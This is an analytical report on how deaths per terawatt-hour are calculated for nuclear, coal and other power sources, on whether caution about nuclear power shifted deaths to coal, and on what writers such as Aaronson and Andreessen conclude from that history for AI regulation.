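# Deaths per terawatt-hour and nuclear overcaution as a lesson for AI regulation

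## How are deaths per terawatt-hour calculated, and does nuclear power's low rank hold up?

Deaths per terawatt-hour measures how dangerous a source of electricity is. Researchers estimate how many people died from the source's accidents and air pollution, then divide by the electricity it produced. One terawatt-hour (TWh) is a billion kilowatt-hours, roughly what 150,000 people in the European Union use in a year. Coal and oil usually rank as the deadliest sources, while nuclear power ranks near the bottom, close to wind and solar.

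The ranking also turns up in debates about how to regulate artificial intelligence (AI), as the first step of a four-step argument:

1. Nuclear power kills very few people per TWh.
2. Excessive caution held it back.
3. Coal plants filled the gap and killed far more people.
4. Strict rules on AI would do likewise, by blocking benefits larger than the harms they prevent.

People who argue this way often blame the precautionary principle, a family of rules that favour restricting an activity before anyone has proven it harmful. The later steps of their argument all depend on the first, which relies on deaths per terawatt-hour, a statistic that combines counted deaths with estimates from models.

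### From the mine to a death rate

Many popular versions of the ranking take their fossil-fuel figures from Markandya and Wilkinson's *Electricity generation and health* (2007), a review in the medical journal *The Lancet*. The two researchers used a fuel-cycle method from ExternE, a European research project that began in the 1990s. In this method, analysts add up the deaths from a fuel's extraction, transport, conversion into electricity and waste disposal.

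Accident deaths come from records. Pollution deaths need a chain of models, which Masse (2024), in *Sanitary energy costs*, sets out. The analyst starts with what leaves the chimney and estimates how far it raises the concentration of fine particles where people live. Within about 50 km a simple plume model will do. Farther away the model has to include chemistry, because sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides turn into particles as they travel. The last link converts exposure into deaths, using studies that followed large groups of people for decades. If a population has y₀ deaths a year, then removing a plant's contribution Δx to the particle concentration would avoid

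y₀ × (1 − e^(−βΔx))

deaths, where β is the slope that those studies found. Masse puts the slope at 7 to 14% more deaths for every additional 10 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre. Suppose a plant adds 0.1 micrograms to the air of a city where 10,000 people die each year. With a slope of 10%, the formula attributes about ten of those deaths to the plant. No doctor could say which ten.

For nuclear power, researchers estimate radiation doses from radioactive releases, then cancers from those doses. The second step uses the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, with no safe level.

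Sauvons le Climat (2023), a French climate association, reproduces the components of Markandya and Wilkinson's rates. The table shows them alongside the rates in Our World in Data's *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?*, probably the best-known version of the comparison.

| Source | Accidents | Pollution or radiation | Markandya and Wilkinson, total | Our World in Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
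| Lignite (brown coal) | 0.12 | 32.6 | 32.72 | 32.72 |
| Coal | 0.12 | 24.5 | 24.62 | 24.62 |
| Oil | 0.03 | 18.4 | 18.43 | 18.43 |
| Biomass | – | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Gas | 0.02 | 2.8 | 2.82 | 2.82 |
| Hydropower | – | – | – | 1.3 |
| Nuclear | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Wind | – | – | – | 0.04 |
| Solar | – | – | – | 0.02 |

The method isn't precise enough to justify two decimal places. *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power* (Kharecha and Hansen, 2013) restates the original uncertainty ranges, which run from about a quarter of each fossil fuel figure to four times that figure.

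### Where the figure of 0.03 comes from

Our World in Data keeps the fossil and biomass rates unchanged and replaces the nuclear one. It assumes 433 deaths from the 1986 Chernobyl accident in Soviet Ukraine and 2,314 from the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, and divides by all the nuclear electricity that the world produced from 1965 to 2021:

(433 + 2,314) / 96,876 TWh = 0.028, or about 0.03 deaths per TWh.

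The documentation contains a small error that doesn't affect the rate. The article's endnote breaks the Chernobyl figure into 30 early deaths, 19 later deaths among survivors of acute radiation sickness and 369 deaths in the general population, for a total of 418. The companion article, Our World in Data's *What was the death toll from Chernobyl and Fukushima?*, lists 384 deaths in the general population, for a total of 433. The difference of 15 equals the number of thyroid cancer deaths already recorded by 2005, so someone probably subtracted them by mistake.

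The make-up of the total matters more. Fukushima accounts for 2,314 deaths, or 84% of the total. The Japanese government attributes one of them, a worker's death from lung cancer, to radiation. The other 2,313 people died from the stress and disruption of evacuation, which included moving patients out of care and housing families in gyms and schools for months. More than 160,000 people left the area. An earthquake and tsunami had just struck the same region, so nobody can cleanly separate the deaths they caused from those caused by the evacuation. Nobody knows how many people would have died if they had stayed, either. Without the evacuation deaths, the nuclear rate would fall to about 0.004 deaths per terawatt-hour.

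The figure of 0.03 is also incomplete, because it covers two disasters but leaves out deaths from ordinary workplace accidents in the nuclear fuel cycle. Markandya and Wilkinson had put those at about 0.02 per TWh. Adding them would raise the figure by about two-thirds, to roughly 0.05, but that increase is trivial compared with coal's death rate.

### Counted deaths beside modelled deaths

The comparison uses modelled deaths for coal but mostly counted deaths for nuclear power. One way to address this is to count only accidents for both. Coal then has 0.12 deaths per TWh and nuclear has 0.03, so the gap is fourfold instead of 800-fold. Gas has 0.02, about the same as nuclear, so nuclear power's advantage over gas depends entirely on the pollution models.

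Those models also assume no safe level of exposure, in their case to fine particles. *The Risk of Coal Production*, a page on the nuclear engineering website Nuc Eng, traces the coal rates back to the ExternE documents, where the researchers made that assumption. The page finds it hard to believe that a one-gigawatt coal plant would kill more than 250 people a year, as a rate of 30 deaths per TWh implies. Someone who rejects the linear no-threshold model for radiation but accepts the same kind of model for fine particles owes an explanation.

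Deaths from air pollution can be reasonably estimated because researchers have observed the effects of particles at the concentrations people ordinarily breathe. *Energy and Human Health* (Smith, Frumkin and colleagues, 2013) reviews long-term studies that link fine particles to deaths from heart and lung disease, with no clear safe threshold. It also describes a natural experiment in Dublin, which ended household coal burning in 1990. Black smoke then fell by about two-thirds, cardiovascular deaths by 10% and respiratory deaths by 15%. There is less evidence about the effects of radiation at very low doses, as the dispute over Chernobyl shows.

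The other remedy is to model both sources, which means taking the high Chernobyl estimates seriously.

### How many people did Chernobyl kill?

Estimates of Chernobyl's death toll run from under 100 to about 60,000. The lowest count only confirmed deaths. Two workers died in the explosion, and 28 workers and firefighters died of acute radiation sickness within weeks. By 2006, another 19 people who had survived radiation sickness had died, most from causes unrelated to radiation. Some children who drank contaminated milk later developed thyroid cancer, and a United Nations scientific committee attributed about a quarter of 19,233 cases, or 4,808, to the accident. Our World in Data applies death rates of 2 to 8% to the attributed cases, which gives 96 to 385 deaths, and uses the higher figure.

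WHO's *Chernobyl* (2005), a news release on the findings of more than 100 scientists, put the eventual death toll at up to 4,000. According to the Hong Kong Observatory's *How many people died and how many more are likely to die*, that figure covers only the roughly 600,000 people with the highest exposures (emergency workers, evacuees and residents of the most contaminated areas), and 3,940 of the deaths are projections.

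Larger estimates extend the linear no-threshold model to everyone the fallout reached. WISE International, an anti-nuclear group, starts from the International Atomic Energy Agency's estimated collective dose of 600,000 person-sieverts, which is the sum of all individual doses over 50 years. It multiplies this by 0.1 cancer deaths per person-sievert to get 60,000 deaths. A risk factor of 0.05, which some analysts prefer, gives 30,000. The model gives the same death toll whether 600,000 people receive one sievert each or 600 million people receive a thousandth of a sievert each. Masse reports that the Paul Scherrer Institute, a Swiss research centre, estimates 9,000 to 33,000 deaths, depending on whether the sum includes populations with minute doses.

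Nobody can check these projections against death records, because even several thousand additional cancers would be too few to detect among the millions of cancer deaths that the same populations would have had anyway. Our World in Data leans towards the low estimates, partly because one study found no higher cancer rates in the parts of Ukraine nearest the plant. Masse notes that no data show risk to be proportional to dose below 100 millisieverts, and that scientists keep the assumption as a precaution. Karamoskos's *Nuclear power & public health*, however, quotes the US National Academy of Sciences, which in 2006 judged it unlikely that there is a dose below which radiation causes no cancer. *Exposure to Radiation and Health Outcomes* (2009), a report from the Canadian think tank CCPA, describes a study of some 407,000 nuclear workers in 15 countries which found that cancer deaths rose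 with dose, although the average dose was only 19.4 millisieverts.

Ranking nuclear power does not require settling this dispute. The next table shows the nuclear death rate under each estimate, with Fukushima's deaths held at 2,314 throughout.

| Chernobyl deaths | Source of the estimate | Nuclear deaths per TWh |
|---|---|---|
| 433 | Our World in Data | 0.03 |
| 4,000 | WHO | 0.07 |
| 9,000–33,000 | Paul Scherrer Institute, in Masse | 0.12–0.36 |
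| 60,000 | WISE International | 0.64 |

A rate of 0.64 deaths per terawatt-hour would make nuclear power more than 20 times as deadly as Our World in Data's figure implies, but still less than a quarter as deadly as gas. To match gas, nuclear power would have to have caused about 273,000 deaths by 2021, a hundred times Our World in Data's count. To match coal, it would have to have caused about 2.4 million.

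### What the rate leaves out

The most serious omission is deaths among uranium miners. They breathe radon, a radioactive gas, in underground mines, and Masse reports that more than 10,000 of them have died of lung cancer since 1946, including over 7,000 in the former East Germany. Some would have developed the disease anyway, and much of the East German ore went into Soviet weapons. Even if all 10,000 deaths were attributed to electricity generation, they would add only 0.10 deaths per TWh. With the figure of 60,000 deaths for Chernobyl also included, the rate would be about 0.75.

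Coal's rate also omits miners' illnesses. CCPA points out that Markandya and Wilkinson's worker figures include fatal accidents but not occupational disease, and that up to 12% of coal miners develop potentially fatal lung conditions. Masse reports that more than 500,000 miners in China alone live with dust disease of the lungs. Counting miners' illnesses would raise the rates for both coal and nuclear power, but there is no sign that it would reverse their order. Counting non-fatal illness in general widens nuclear power's advantage, since Kharecha and Hansen estimate about ten serious illnesses per death for fossil fuels and about three for nuclear power.

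Leaving out displacement and lost land is harder to defend, because they make up much of the harm from a reactor accident. Smith and colleagues report that Chernobyl led to the resettlement of 400,000 people. Researchers found lasting anxiety and depression among them, and more suicides among cleanup workers. Death rates also don't count the loss of a town that its residents can no longer enter. Other energy sources displace people too. China's Three Gorges Dam displaced 1.8 million, and open-pit lignite mines destroy villages, but those evictions are planned, while people near a reactor accident get hours of notice. Someone who cares about such losses can reasonably judge nuclear power more harshly than they would from its death rate alone.

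Death rates don't show how many years of life are lost with each death. Air pollution mostly kills old and sick people, and ExternE assumes about five lost years per death. Masse reproduces an older European tally of years of life lost per TWh, with 122 for coal, 32 for gas, 12 for solar, 9 for nuclear and 6 for wind. Coal is about 14 times as harmful as nuclear power in this tally, but 800 times as deadly by Our World in Data's rates. Nuclear power ranks near the bottom on either measure, but claims that it is "hundreds of times safer" depend on which one is used.

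### One event can make the rate

A death rate based on a short record can leave out rare disasters, as hydropower shows. Our World in Data counts about 176,000 deaths from hydropower accidents between 1965 and 2021, of which 171,000 followed the failure of one Chinese dam, Banqiao, in 1975. Hydropower's rate is 1.3 deaths per TWh with Banqiao included and 0.04, about the same as wind, without it. An analyst who calculated the rate in 1974 could not have foreseen the higher figure.

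Hydropower's death rate is still uncertain. The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Essentials* describes the 171,000 as including both direct and indirect deaths. The Paul Scherrer Institute's accident data, which Masse reproduces, attribute only about 30,000 early deaths to hydropower worldwide from 1970 to 2018. Dividing that by the same electricity output would give about 0.2 deaths per terawatt-hour.

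A nuclear accident with Banqiao's death toll would raise nuclear power's rate to about 1.8 deaths per TWh, still below that of gas. A larger accident could raise it further, and the record so far is weak evidence of how likely one is. If accidents that each killed a million people happened at random, on average once in 357,000 TWh (about every 130 years at today's output), they would add 2.8 deaths per TWh, enough on their own to make nuclear power as deadly as gas. Yet the chance of seeing none in the first 96,876 TWh would be e^(−0.27), or 76%, so a record without one is likely even if the danger is real.

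Evidence that the tail risk (the small chance of a very large loss) is low must therefore come from engineering. Some of it is reassuring. Chernobyl's reactor had no containment structure, and its power rose as cooling water boiled away, a combination that Fukushima's reactors did not share. Other risks are hard to estimate. Markandya and Wilkinson name terrorist attack and the diversion of nuclear material into weapons among the reasons for public concern, and Kharecha and Hansen leave weapons proliferation out of their analysis because the uncertainties are too large. The difficulty of estimating such risks is the weakest point in the case for nuclear power's low rank, and it matters for AI too, which has a far shorter record.

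### Nuclear, wind and solar

The order of the three safest sources means very little. Our World in Data's rates for wind (0.04) and solar (0.02) come from a database of energy accidents that Benjamin Sovacool and colleagues published in 2016. They searched academic databases and news reports for events from 1990 to 2013 that killed at least one person or caused at least $50,000 in damage. The search covered only reports written in or translated into English, and the results include doubtful cases, such as a water tank that burst during a test at a solar factory. Masse adds that no one has an overall count of deaths from installing rooftop solar panels, and that the most complete list of wind accidents may include fewer than a tenth of them.

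A difference of one or two hundredths of a death per terawatt-hour is too small to matter compared with such gaps. Using the WHO's figure of 4,000 Chernobyl deaths instead of 433 raises nuclear power's death rate from between those of wind and solar to above both. Our World in Data warns against ranking the three.

### Coal has no single rate

The fossil figures describe European power plants, which have good pollution controls, while the nuclear figure includes the worst accident of the Soviet programme. Using these figures for a worldwide comparison therefore makes nuclear power look worse relative to fossil fuels than it should. Markandya and Wilkinson cite 77 deaths per TWh for a coal plant in China, about three times the European rate of 24.62. Our World in Data takes newer estimates of deaths from all air pollution and assigns 12% to electricity, which gives 1.1 to 2.55 million deaths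 a year. Applying the European rates worldwide gives 280,000. If coal's rate is too low by the same factor as the total, its world average is between 93 and 224 deaths per TWh. This method is rough, since it scales coal, oil and gas alike, but both its result and the Chinese figure suggest that 24.62 is too low for much of the world.

In the United States, by contrast, the rate has fallen. In *Mortality risk from United States coal electricity generation*, Henneman, Choirat and colleagues (2023) modelled how sulphur dioxide from 480 coal plants spread and turned into particles, and matched the exposure to death records for Americans aged 65 and over. They attributed more than 43,000 deaths a year to coal between 1999 and 2007, and 1,600 in 2020. American coal plants generated roughly 1,950 TWh a year in the earlier period and 770 TWh in 2020, so the implied rate fell from about 22 deaths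 per TWh to about 2. Plant closures reduced total deaths, but the lower rate means that coal electricity also became much cleaner. At the Keystone plant in Pennsylvania, average deaths fell from 640 a year to 80 after the owners installed scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from the exhaust.

The figure of 2 deaths per terawatt-hour is probably somewhat low. It omits everyone under 65, and a comparison with air monitors suggested that the model may exaggerate the decline in exposure. Even uncorrected, it is about 70 times Our World in Data's nuclear rate, and nearly three times the rate of 0.75 that results from counting 60,000 Chernobyl deaths and every miner's lung cancer against nuclear power. So nuclear power has a better record than even well-scrubbed coal, though the margin is modest under the higher nuclear estimate. The number of lives saved by running a reactor, or lost by closing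 one, depends heavily on which fossil plant runs in its place and in which decade.

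## Did caution about nuclear power shift deaths to coal?

Caution about nuclear power can mean that governments close working reactors, that regulators make new ones more expensive, or that the public opposes nuclear plants. After a closure, researchers can observe which other plants increased their output. For reactors that were never built, they have to estimate what would have happened under a different policy, and their estimates of the death toll vary enormously. Public opposition affects deaths only through closures and cancelled projects, so it has no separate death toll.

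### When working reactors close

The best evidence comes from Germany. After the Fukushima accident, Angela Merkel's government closed eight of the country's seventeen reactors in 2011, and two more had shut by the end of 2017. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, treat the closures as close to an experiment, because politics drove the decision and the plants' economics had not changed. They trained a machine-learning model on hourly data to predict each power plant's output from demand, fuel prices, weather and other conditions, then ran it with and without the closures.

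The closures removed 53 TWh of nuclear electricity a year. Hard coal supplied 28.5 TWh of the replacement, net imports 10.2 and gas 8.3, and lignite probably supplied most of the rest. Using existing estimates of the harm from power plants' emissions, the researchers attribute more than 1,100 deaths a year to the extra pollution. Applying Markandya and Wilkinson's death rates to the same extra generation gives roughly 900. As a check, the researchers used air monitor readings to estimate how much pollution near each plant rose with its output. That method gave about half the damage, equivalent to some 540 deaths a year, but counted only people living within 20 km of a plant.

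German coal output stayed roughly level from 2011 until 2017 while wind and solar grew fast. The deaths attributed to the nuclear phase-out come from coal plants that would have run less if the reactors had stayed open. The phase-out may have encouraged some of the new wind and solar, but when Jarvis and colleagues allow for that, their estimate of the pollution damage falls by only about an eighth.

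Other estimates of deaths from Germany's phase-out depend on what the analyst assumes replaced nuclear power. A preprint, *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, gives 5,800 avoidable deaths since 2011. WePlanet, a campaign group, gives 19,200, assuming that coal replaced 98% of the lost output. Jarvis and colleagues estimate that coal and lignite together replaced about two-thirds.

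Closing reactors also removes the risk of an accident. Jarvis and colleagues value that benefit, together with the avoided waste, at $0.2 billion a year. They put the costs of closure at about $12 billion a year, most of which is the value they assign to lost lives. For the benefits to equal the costs, Germany would have needed a one-in-three chance of a Fukushima-scale accident, costing $750 billion, within 21 years. They cite an estimate that the world's reactors together have a 50% chance of an accident at least that severe every 60 to 150 years. Germany had less than 4% of those reactors, so its share of the risk over 21 years was about 1% at most.

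The published version of the study (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) gives a lower cost of €3 to €8 billion a year. *Out of phase* (Deschenes, 2022) explains that this version uses data up to 2019. At €3 billion a year, the break-even chance of an accident would be roughly one in ten, still well above any estimate the researchers cite. Only someone who gives great weight to accidents far worse than Fukushima could justify the closures on safety grounds.

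Japan suspended all its reactors after the Fukushima accident, and the closures caused deaths unrelated to coal smoke. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi found that higher electricity prices led people to use less energy, and that more of them died in very cold weather. They estimated at least 1,280 such deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 cities, which held 28% of Japan's population.

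The government also urged people to save electricity. *Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka 2023) compared regions and periods with different savings targets and found that the campaigns raised mortality, especially on extremely hot days, mainly because people used less air conditioning. The news site Context reports the paper's estimate as 7,710 premature deaths a year from 2011 to 2015, mostly among the elderly. If that is right, the campaigns killed more people in one year than the Fukushima evacuation did in total. But Japan could have told elderly people to keep using air conditioning even with the reactors shut down, so the handling of the shortage is as much to blame for these deaths as the shutdown itself.

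An American case shows why closing a nuclear plant isn't always overcaution, meaning restriction that causes more harm than it prevents. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partially melted down in 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission intensified its inspections. In 1985 the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, shut its Browns Ferry and Sequoyah nuclear plants. Severnini's *Nuclear Shutdown, Coal Power Generation, and Infant Health* (2014) found that coal plants replaced the lost electricity one for one. The Paradise coal plant increased its output most, according to Science News' *When coal replaces a cleaner energy source, health is on the line*. Severnini compared births in the 18 months before and after the shutdowns, using counties whose coal plants had barely changed their output as controls. In the worst-affected counties, babies were about 134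 grams (about 5%) lighter after the shutdowns.

Severnini measured birth weight, which is linked to later illness, and did not estimate deaths. He also reports that NRC inspectors had found 652 violations at Browns Ferry in four years, and that a contractor concluded operators could not safely shut down Sequoyah's reactors in an accident. Closing the plants led to harmful coal pollution, but nobody knows how much harm running them would have caused.

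### Reactors that nobody built

Estimates for nuclear power as a whole are much larger. Kharecha and Hansen estimated that reactors prevented 1.84 million deaths and 64 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions between 1971 and 2009. Coal emits about a million tonnes per TWh, so those emissions correspond to about 64,000 TWh of coal power, or 29 deaths prevented per TWh. The rate is that high only because they assumed coal would have replaced nearly all the nuclear electricity. Their estimate also covers reactors that did run, so it doesn't directly measure how many deaths caution caused.

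In *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*, Lang (2017) models two scenarios in which the industry's early growth continued. In the cautious one, the world keeps adding 30 gigawatts of reactors a year after 1985. The other extends a curve fitted to construction starts from 1960 to 1976. By 2015, nuclear power in this second scenario has replaced all coal-fired and three-quarters of gas-fired electricity, generating an additional 186,000 TWh and avoiding 9.5 million deaths.

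Lang assumes 60 deaths per TWh for coal. With Markandya and Wilkinson's European rates, the same scenario gives about 3.9 million deaths, and the cautious one about 1.7 million. A rate of 60 may well be reasonable for the world, since many coal plants are dirtier than Europe's. The extrapolation is much harder to defend, because an industry's growth in its first two decades is a poor guide to its growth in the next four. Lang also doesn't investigate why growth stopped. Even if his total were right, it would include deaths due to everything that stopped nuclear growth, and caution was only part of that.

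Poberejsky and Gex (2024), in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, try to isolate the effect of the Three Mile Island accident and the regulatory response to it. They used a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other countries chosen to resemble the United States before 1979, and concluded that the country would otherwise have about 200 more reactors today. They applied the same method to nuclear patents and, from a link between patents and reactor size, inferred that reactors would have been about three times as powerful. In this scenario, nuclear power would supply 94% of the grid, coal would have disappeared by 2002 and gas by 2010, and 2.3 million people would have avoided premature death.

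The threefold increase in power is implausible. Manufacturers already offered reactors of nearly 1.5 gigawatts in the late 1970s, and the largest today are not much bigger, even in countries that never stopped building. The death toll also looks high. It averages about 55,000 a year from 1979 to 2020, more than the 43,000 a year that Henneman and colleagues attributed to American coal plants between 1999 and 2007. Their count omits people under 65, and pollution was worse in the 1980s, but the new reactors would have needed years to displace the coal plants.

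### An American estimate, reworked

Jeffrey Heninger makes a simpler calculation in *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), one of AI Impacts' case studies of technologies that societies chose not to pursue. The United States generates about 4,000 TWh of electricity a year. Heninger supposes that 20% of this, or 800 TWh, moves to nuclear power. Replacing coal, at 25 deaths per TWh, would save 800 × 25 = 20,000 lives a year. Replacing gas, at 3 deaths per TWh, would save 2,400, which he rounds to 2,000.

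The result depends heavily on the date, because the American coal death rate implied by Henneman and colleagues' study fell from about 22 per TWh to about 2 by 2020. There was also less coal power left to replace. Coal's share of American electricity fell from 45% in 2010 to 20% in 2022, and by 2020 all American coal plants together generated slightly less than Heninger's 800 TWh.

*Nuclear Power Generation Phase-Outs Redistribute US Air Quality and Climate-Related Mortality Risk* (Freese, Chossiere and colleagues, 2023) models the removal of all existing American reactors, which supply about 20% of the country's electricity. In the model, coal, gas and oil plants make up the difference, and the added pollution kills 5,200 people a year.

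| What 800 TWh of nuclear electricity replaces | Deaths per TWh | Lives saved per year |
|---|---|---|
| Coal, at AI Impacts' rate | 25 | 20,000 |
| American coal, 1999–2007 | 22 | 17,600 |
| The fossil mix modelled by Freese and colleagues | 6.5 | 5,200 |
| Gas, at AI Impacts' rate | 3 | 2,400 |
| American coal, 2020 | 2 | 1,600 |

Gas appears deadlier than recent coal only because the two rates come from different methods and periods, and the older gas figure is probably too high for modern American plants. Heninger's figure of 20,000 lives saved per year is a fair estimate for around 2000 if an extra 800 TWh of nuclear electricity a year had displaced only coal, but it is several times too high for the 2020s.

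### Why reactors became so expensive

These estimates are evidence against regulators only if regulation stopped construction. Construction costs did rise. Lang calculates that each doubling of the world's nuclear capacity cut American construction costs by 23% until the late 1960s and raised them by 94% after that. AI Impacts reports that American reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much.

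Heninger refers readers to critics of American regulation for an explanation, among them Jack Devanney, who wrote *Why Nuclear Power Has Been a Flop* (2020), and Jason Crawford, who reviewed the book. Both blame ALARA, the rule that operators keep radiation exposure "as low as reasonably achievable". ALARA rests on the linear no-threshold model, under which every dose does some harm, so every reduction does some good and no plant is ever safe enough. Crawford argues that "reasonable" comes to mean whatever the industry can afford. When a better design makes reactors cheaper, regulators can require owners to spend the savings on further protection, so nuclear power never becomes much cheaper than its rivals. ALARA need not work this way, since the NRC's definition includes weighing an improvement's cost against its benefit, and it's unclear how much of the ninefold increase ALARA explains.

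Heninger considers rule changes during construction especially damaging. A builder who has already poured concrete may have to tear out finished work while interest accrues on a plant that isn't earning anything. Construction makes up about 80% of the cost of nuclear electricity, so these delays raise costs more than they would at a gas plant, where fuel is a much larger share of the total.

South Korea is evidence that nuclear construction costs need not rise. Its costs have fallen since the 1970s and are about a quarter of American ones. Heninger calculates that at Korean construction costs, American nuclear electricity would fall from $150 to $60 per megawatt-hour. But regulation is not the only difference between the two countries, and the Korean programme had a scandal over counterfeit parts in 2013, so some of its savings may not be worth copying.

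Even at $60 per megawatt-hour, nuclear power would be cheaper only than coal, which Heninger puts at $70 to $160. Gas costs $40 to $70. Since gas became cheap, American utilities would have had little commercial reason to build reactors even at Korean prices, and many new reactors would have competed with gas as well as coal.

The nuclear industry was already in trouble before Three Mile Island. Electricity demand grew more slowly than utilities had expected, and about 40% of reactor cancellations came before the accident. Poberejsky and Gex describe a public utility in Washington State whose attempt to build five reactors on three sites with three different designs ended in the second-largest municipal bond default in American history. The accident still mattered. Utilities abandoned three reactors during construction before 1979 and 32 between 1980 and 1984.

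More recent failures are harder to blame on licensing. In 2012 the NRC approved two reactors at Vogtle in Georgia and two at V.C. Summer in South Carolina. The Vogtle reactors started up about seven years late, at more than twice the original budget. Summer's owners abandoned theirs in 2017 after spending about $9 billion. No other American reactor begun since 1978 has been finished besides the two at Vogtle. Regulation was probably a major cause of the slowdown in the 1970s, but cheap gas and poor construction management have mattered more since 2010.

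### Public opposition

Voters have sometimes stopped nuclear power directly. Italy held a referendum in 1987, after Chernobyl, and had closed all four of its plants by 1990. A later government planned new ones, but 94% of voters rejected them in 2011. In Germany, 81% of residents supported the phase-out in a 2015 survey. In the United States, protesters stopped individual projects, such as a plant at Bodega Bay in California in the early 1960s, but never won a national ban. Heninger is unsure whether activists deliberately used safety rules to slow the industry or whether the NRC just had no incentive to keep costs down. France launched its large programme after the 1973 oil crisis without a public or parliamentary debate, and now gets about 70% of its electricity from reactors.

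Deschenes suggests that a reactor accident is vivid and easy to trace, while nobody can link a particular death from air pollution to a particular coal plant. That would explain why the public might unintentionally choose the deadlier option. But some voters may understand the average death rates and still care more about a small chance of losing a whole region, and the death estimates can't show that they are wrong.

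### Coal's rules mattered too

Closing a reactor causes many deaths only if the plants that replace it are dirty. In the Tennessee Valley, Severnini found lower birth weights where particle concentrations exceeded 50 micrograms per cubic metre, at a time when the legal limit was 75. He notes that air quality might not have worsened if regulators had also restricted emissions from the coal plants. Such restrictions could prevent many deaths, since the scrubbers at Keystone cut that plant's death toll by seven-eighths.

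So it is just as accurate to say that governments under-regulated coal as to say that they over-regulated nuclear power. This matters for the comparison with AI because the first description supports stricter rules for the more dangerous technology, while the second supports looser rules for the safer one. Still, a nuclear regulator has no authority over coal plants, so if it knows they will run in a reactor's place, it should count the deaths they will cause.

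### Safe because of the rules?

Reactors have operated under strict rules, so nuclear power's low death rate can't show that they would have been as safe under looser ones. Anyone who cites that rate to argue for deregulation has to explain which rules did not contribute to it.

Some nuclear safeguards clearly prevented accidents. The 2011 tsunami struck both Fukushima Daiichi and the Onagawa plant, which was closer to the epicentre. Onagawa stood on higher ground behind a 14.7-metre sea wall, which could have looked like overcaution before the tsunami, and it shut down safely. Fukushima had a 5.7-metre wall and backup generators in its basements, and three of its reactors melted down.

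People draw opposite conclusions from Three Mile Island. The response to the accident looks excessive because nearby residents received an average dose of 0.017 millisieverts, about two days' worth of natural background radiation. But much of the reactor's core had melted, and the dose was so small largely because the plant had a containment building, an expensive safeguard that Chernobyl lacked. Existing reactors also performed well under the stricter oversight that followed. American plants produced about 60% of their maximum output until 1985 and 90% by 2000, though better management may explain the increase.

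Supporters of looser rules can reply that nuclear power could become many times deadlier and still be safer than coal. This argument is stronger for relaxing ALARA, which mostly concerns small routine doses and has little effect on the chance of a meltdown. Weakening inspections or flood defences would raise the risk of a rare, severe accident by an amount we can't estimate from the record so far.

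### The American overhaul

This dispute reached federal rulemaking in May 2025, when President Trump ordered the NRC to overhaul its regulations. He accused it of guarding against remote risks without regard for the downsides of doing so. He told it to reconsider the linear no-threshold model and ALARA, and to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months. The order set a deadline of November 2026 for the final rules.

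The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, attacked this approach in *Fission for Algorithms* (2025). It argues that governments are using AI data centres' demand for electricity to justify weaker nuclear safeguards, and that faster licensing and political pressure on the NRC put safety at risk.

The changes in Trump's order need separate arguments. Whether to relax ALARA depends on how harmful very low doses are, which scientists still dispute. The case for an 18-month deadline depends on whether reviewers can find a design's dangerous flaws in that time, and deaths per terawatt-hour from older reactors are little help in judging that. Faster licensing may save money, but it would not have rescued the V.C. Summer project, whose owners had held their licences for five years when they abandoned it.

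## What lessons for AI regulation have people drawn from nuclear power?

Some writers conclude from nuclear history that governments should largely leave AI alone. Others want rules based on evidence, or want AI companies to copy nuclear safety practices. Still others take the history as proof that a society can give up a powerful technology and continue to function. Emilia Javorsky bases her argument on deaths per terawatt-hour, while the rest rely mainly on the general history of reactors, their accidents and their opponents.

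### Leave AI alone

In early 2023 some critics wanted companies to withdraw ChatGPT and similar systems until someone could show that they were safe. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on AI safety at OpenAI, answered them in *Should GPT exist?* with the example of the anti-nuclear activists of the 1970s and 1980s. He had never read of one who doubted that they were saving the world from nuclear weapons, meltdowns and radioactive waste. In his account, they burdened reactors with bureaucracy and drove up their cost, which made the world rely more on fossil fuels and led to today's climate crisis. He gives no death rates, and the harm he describes is global warming rather than air pollution.

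Aaronson adds that the anti-nuclear activists would have saved civilisation after all if the warming from fossil fuels turned out to be all that was holding off an ice age. He offers this far-fetched case to explain why he won't endorse anyone's detailed forecast for AI, whether utopian or apocalyptic. His lesson is mainly a warning against certainty, and it applies equally to people who are certain that AI is safe.

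Doubt alone is not a reason to leave AI alone, so he also proposed a rule, which was to wait for visible harm before acting. As far as he knew, ChatGPT had killed nobody, and he suggested that curiosity should outweigh fear until its harms reached perhaps 0.001% of those that people accept from cars, power saws and toasters. He also feared that raising the alarm over every rude chatbot would teach the public to ignore real dangers. Waiting is sensible when harm grows gradually, but it fails for unlikely catastrophes, which may happen without any visible harm beforehand.

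Aaronson says he might accept up to a 2% chance of existential catastrophe in exchange for answers to humanity's greatest questions. One reader commented that nobody could reasonably put the danger from AI below 30%, which would be well over Aaronson's limit. Nuclear history is little help in estimating that probability. Another reader suggested that most anti-nuclear activists had expected fossil fuels to run out soon. If so, they needed a better forecast of what would replace reactors, and being less certain would not have given them one.

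The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen draws a much more confident lesson in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), where he says that any slowdown in AI will cause deaths. He blames the precautionary principle for the loss of nuclear power, writing that it "was invented to prevent the large-scale deployment of civilian nuclear power" (quoted in Techdirt's *New Year's Message*).

West German officials developed the precautionary principle in the early 1970s as part of environmental policy and used it to justify cutting air pollution before scientists had proved the damage, so Andreessen is wrong about its origin. Governments later wrote it into agreements on the North Sea and, in 1992, into the Rio Declaration. Smoke from power stations was one of its early targets, so the principle also restricted coal. Andreessen would have a stronger case against ALARA, which reflects similar thinking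 and did apply to reactors.

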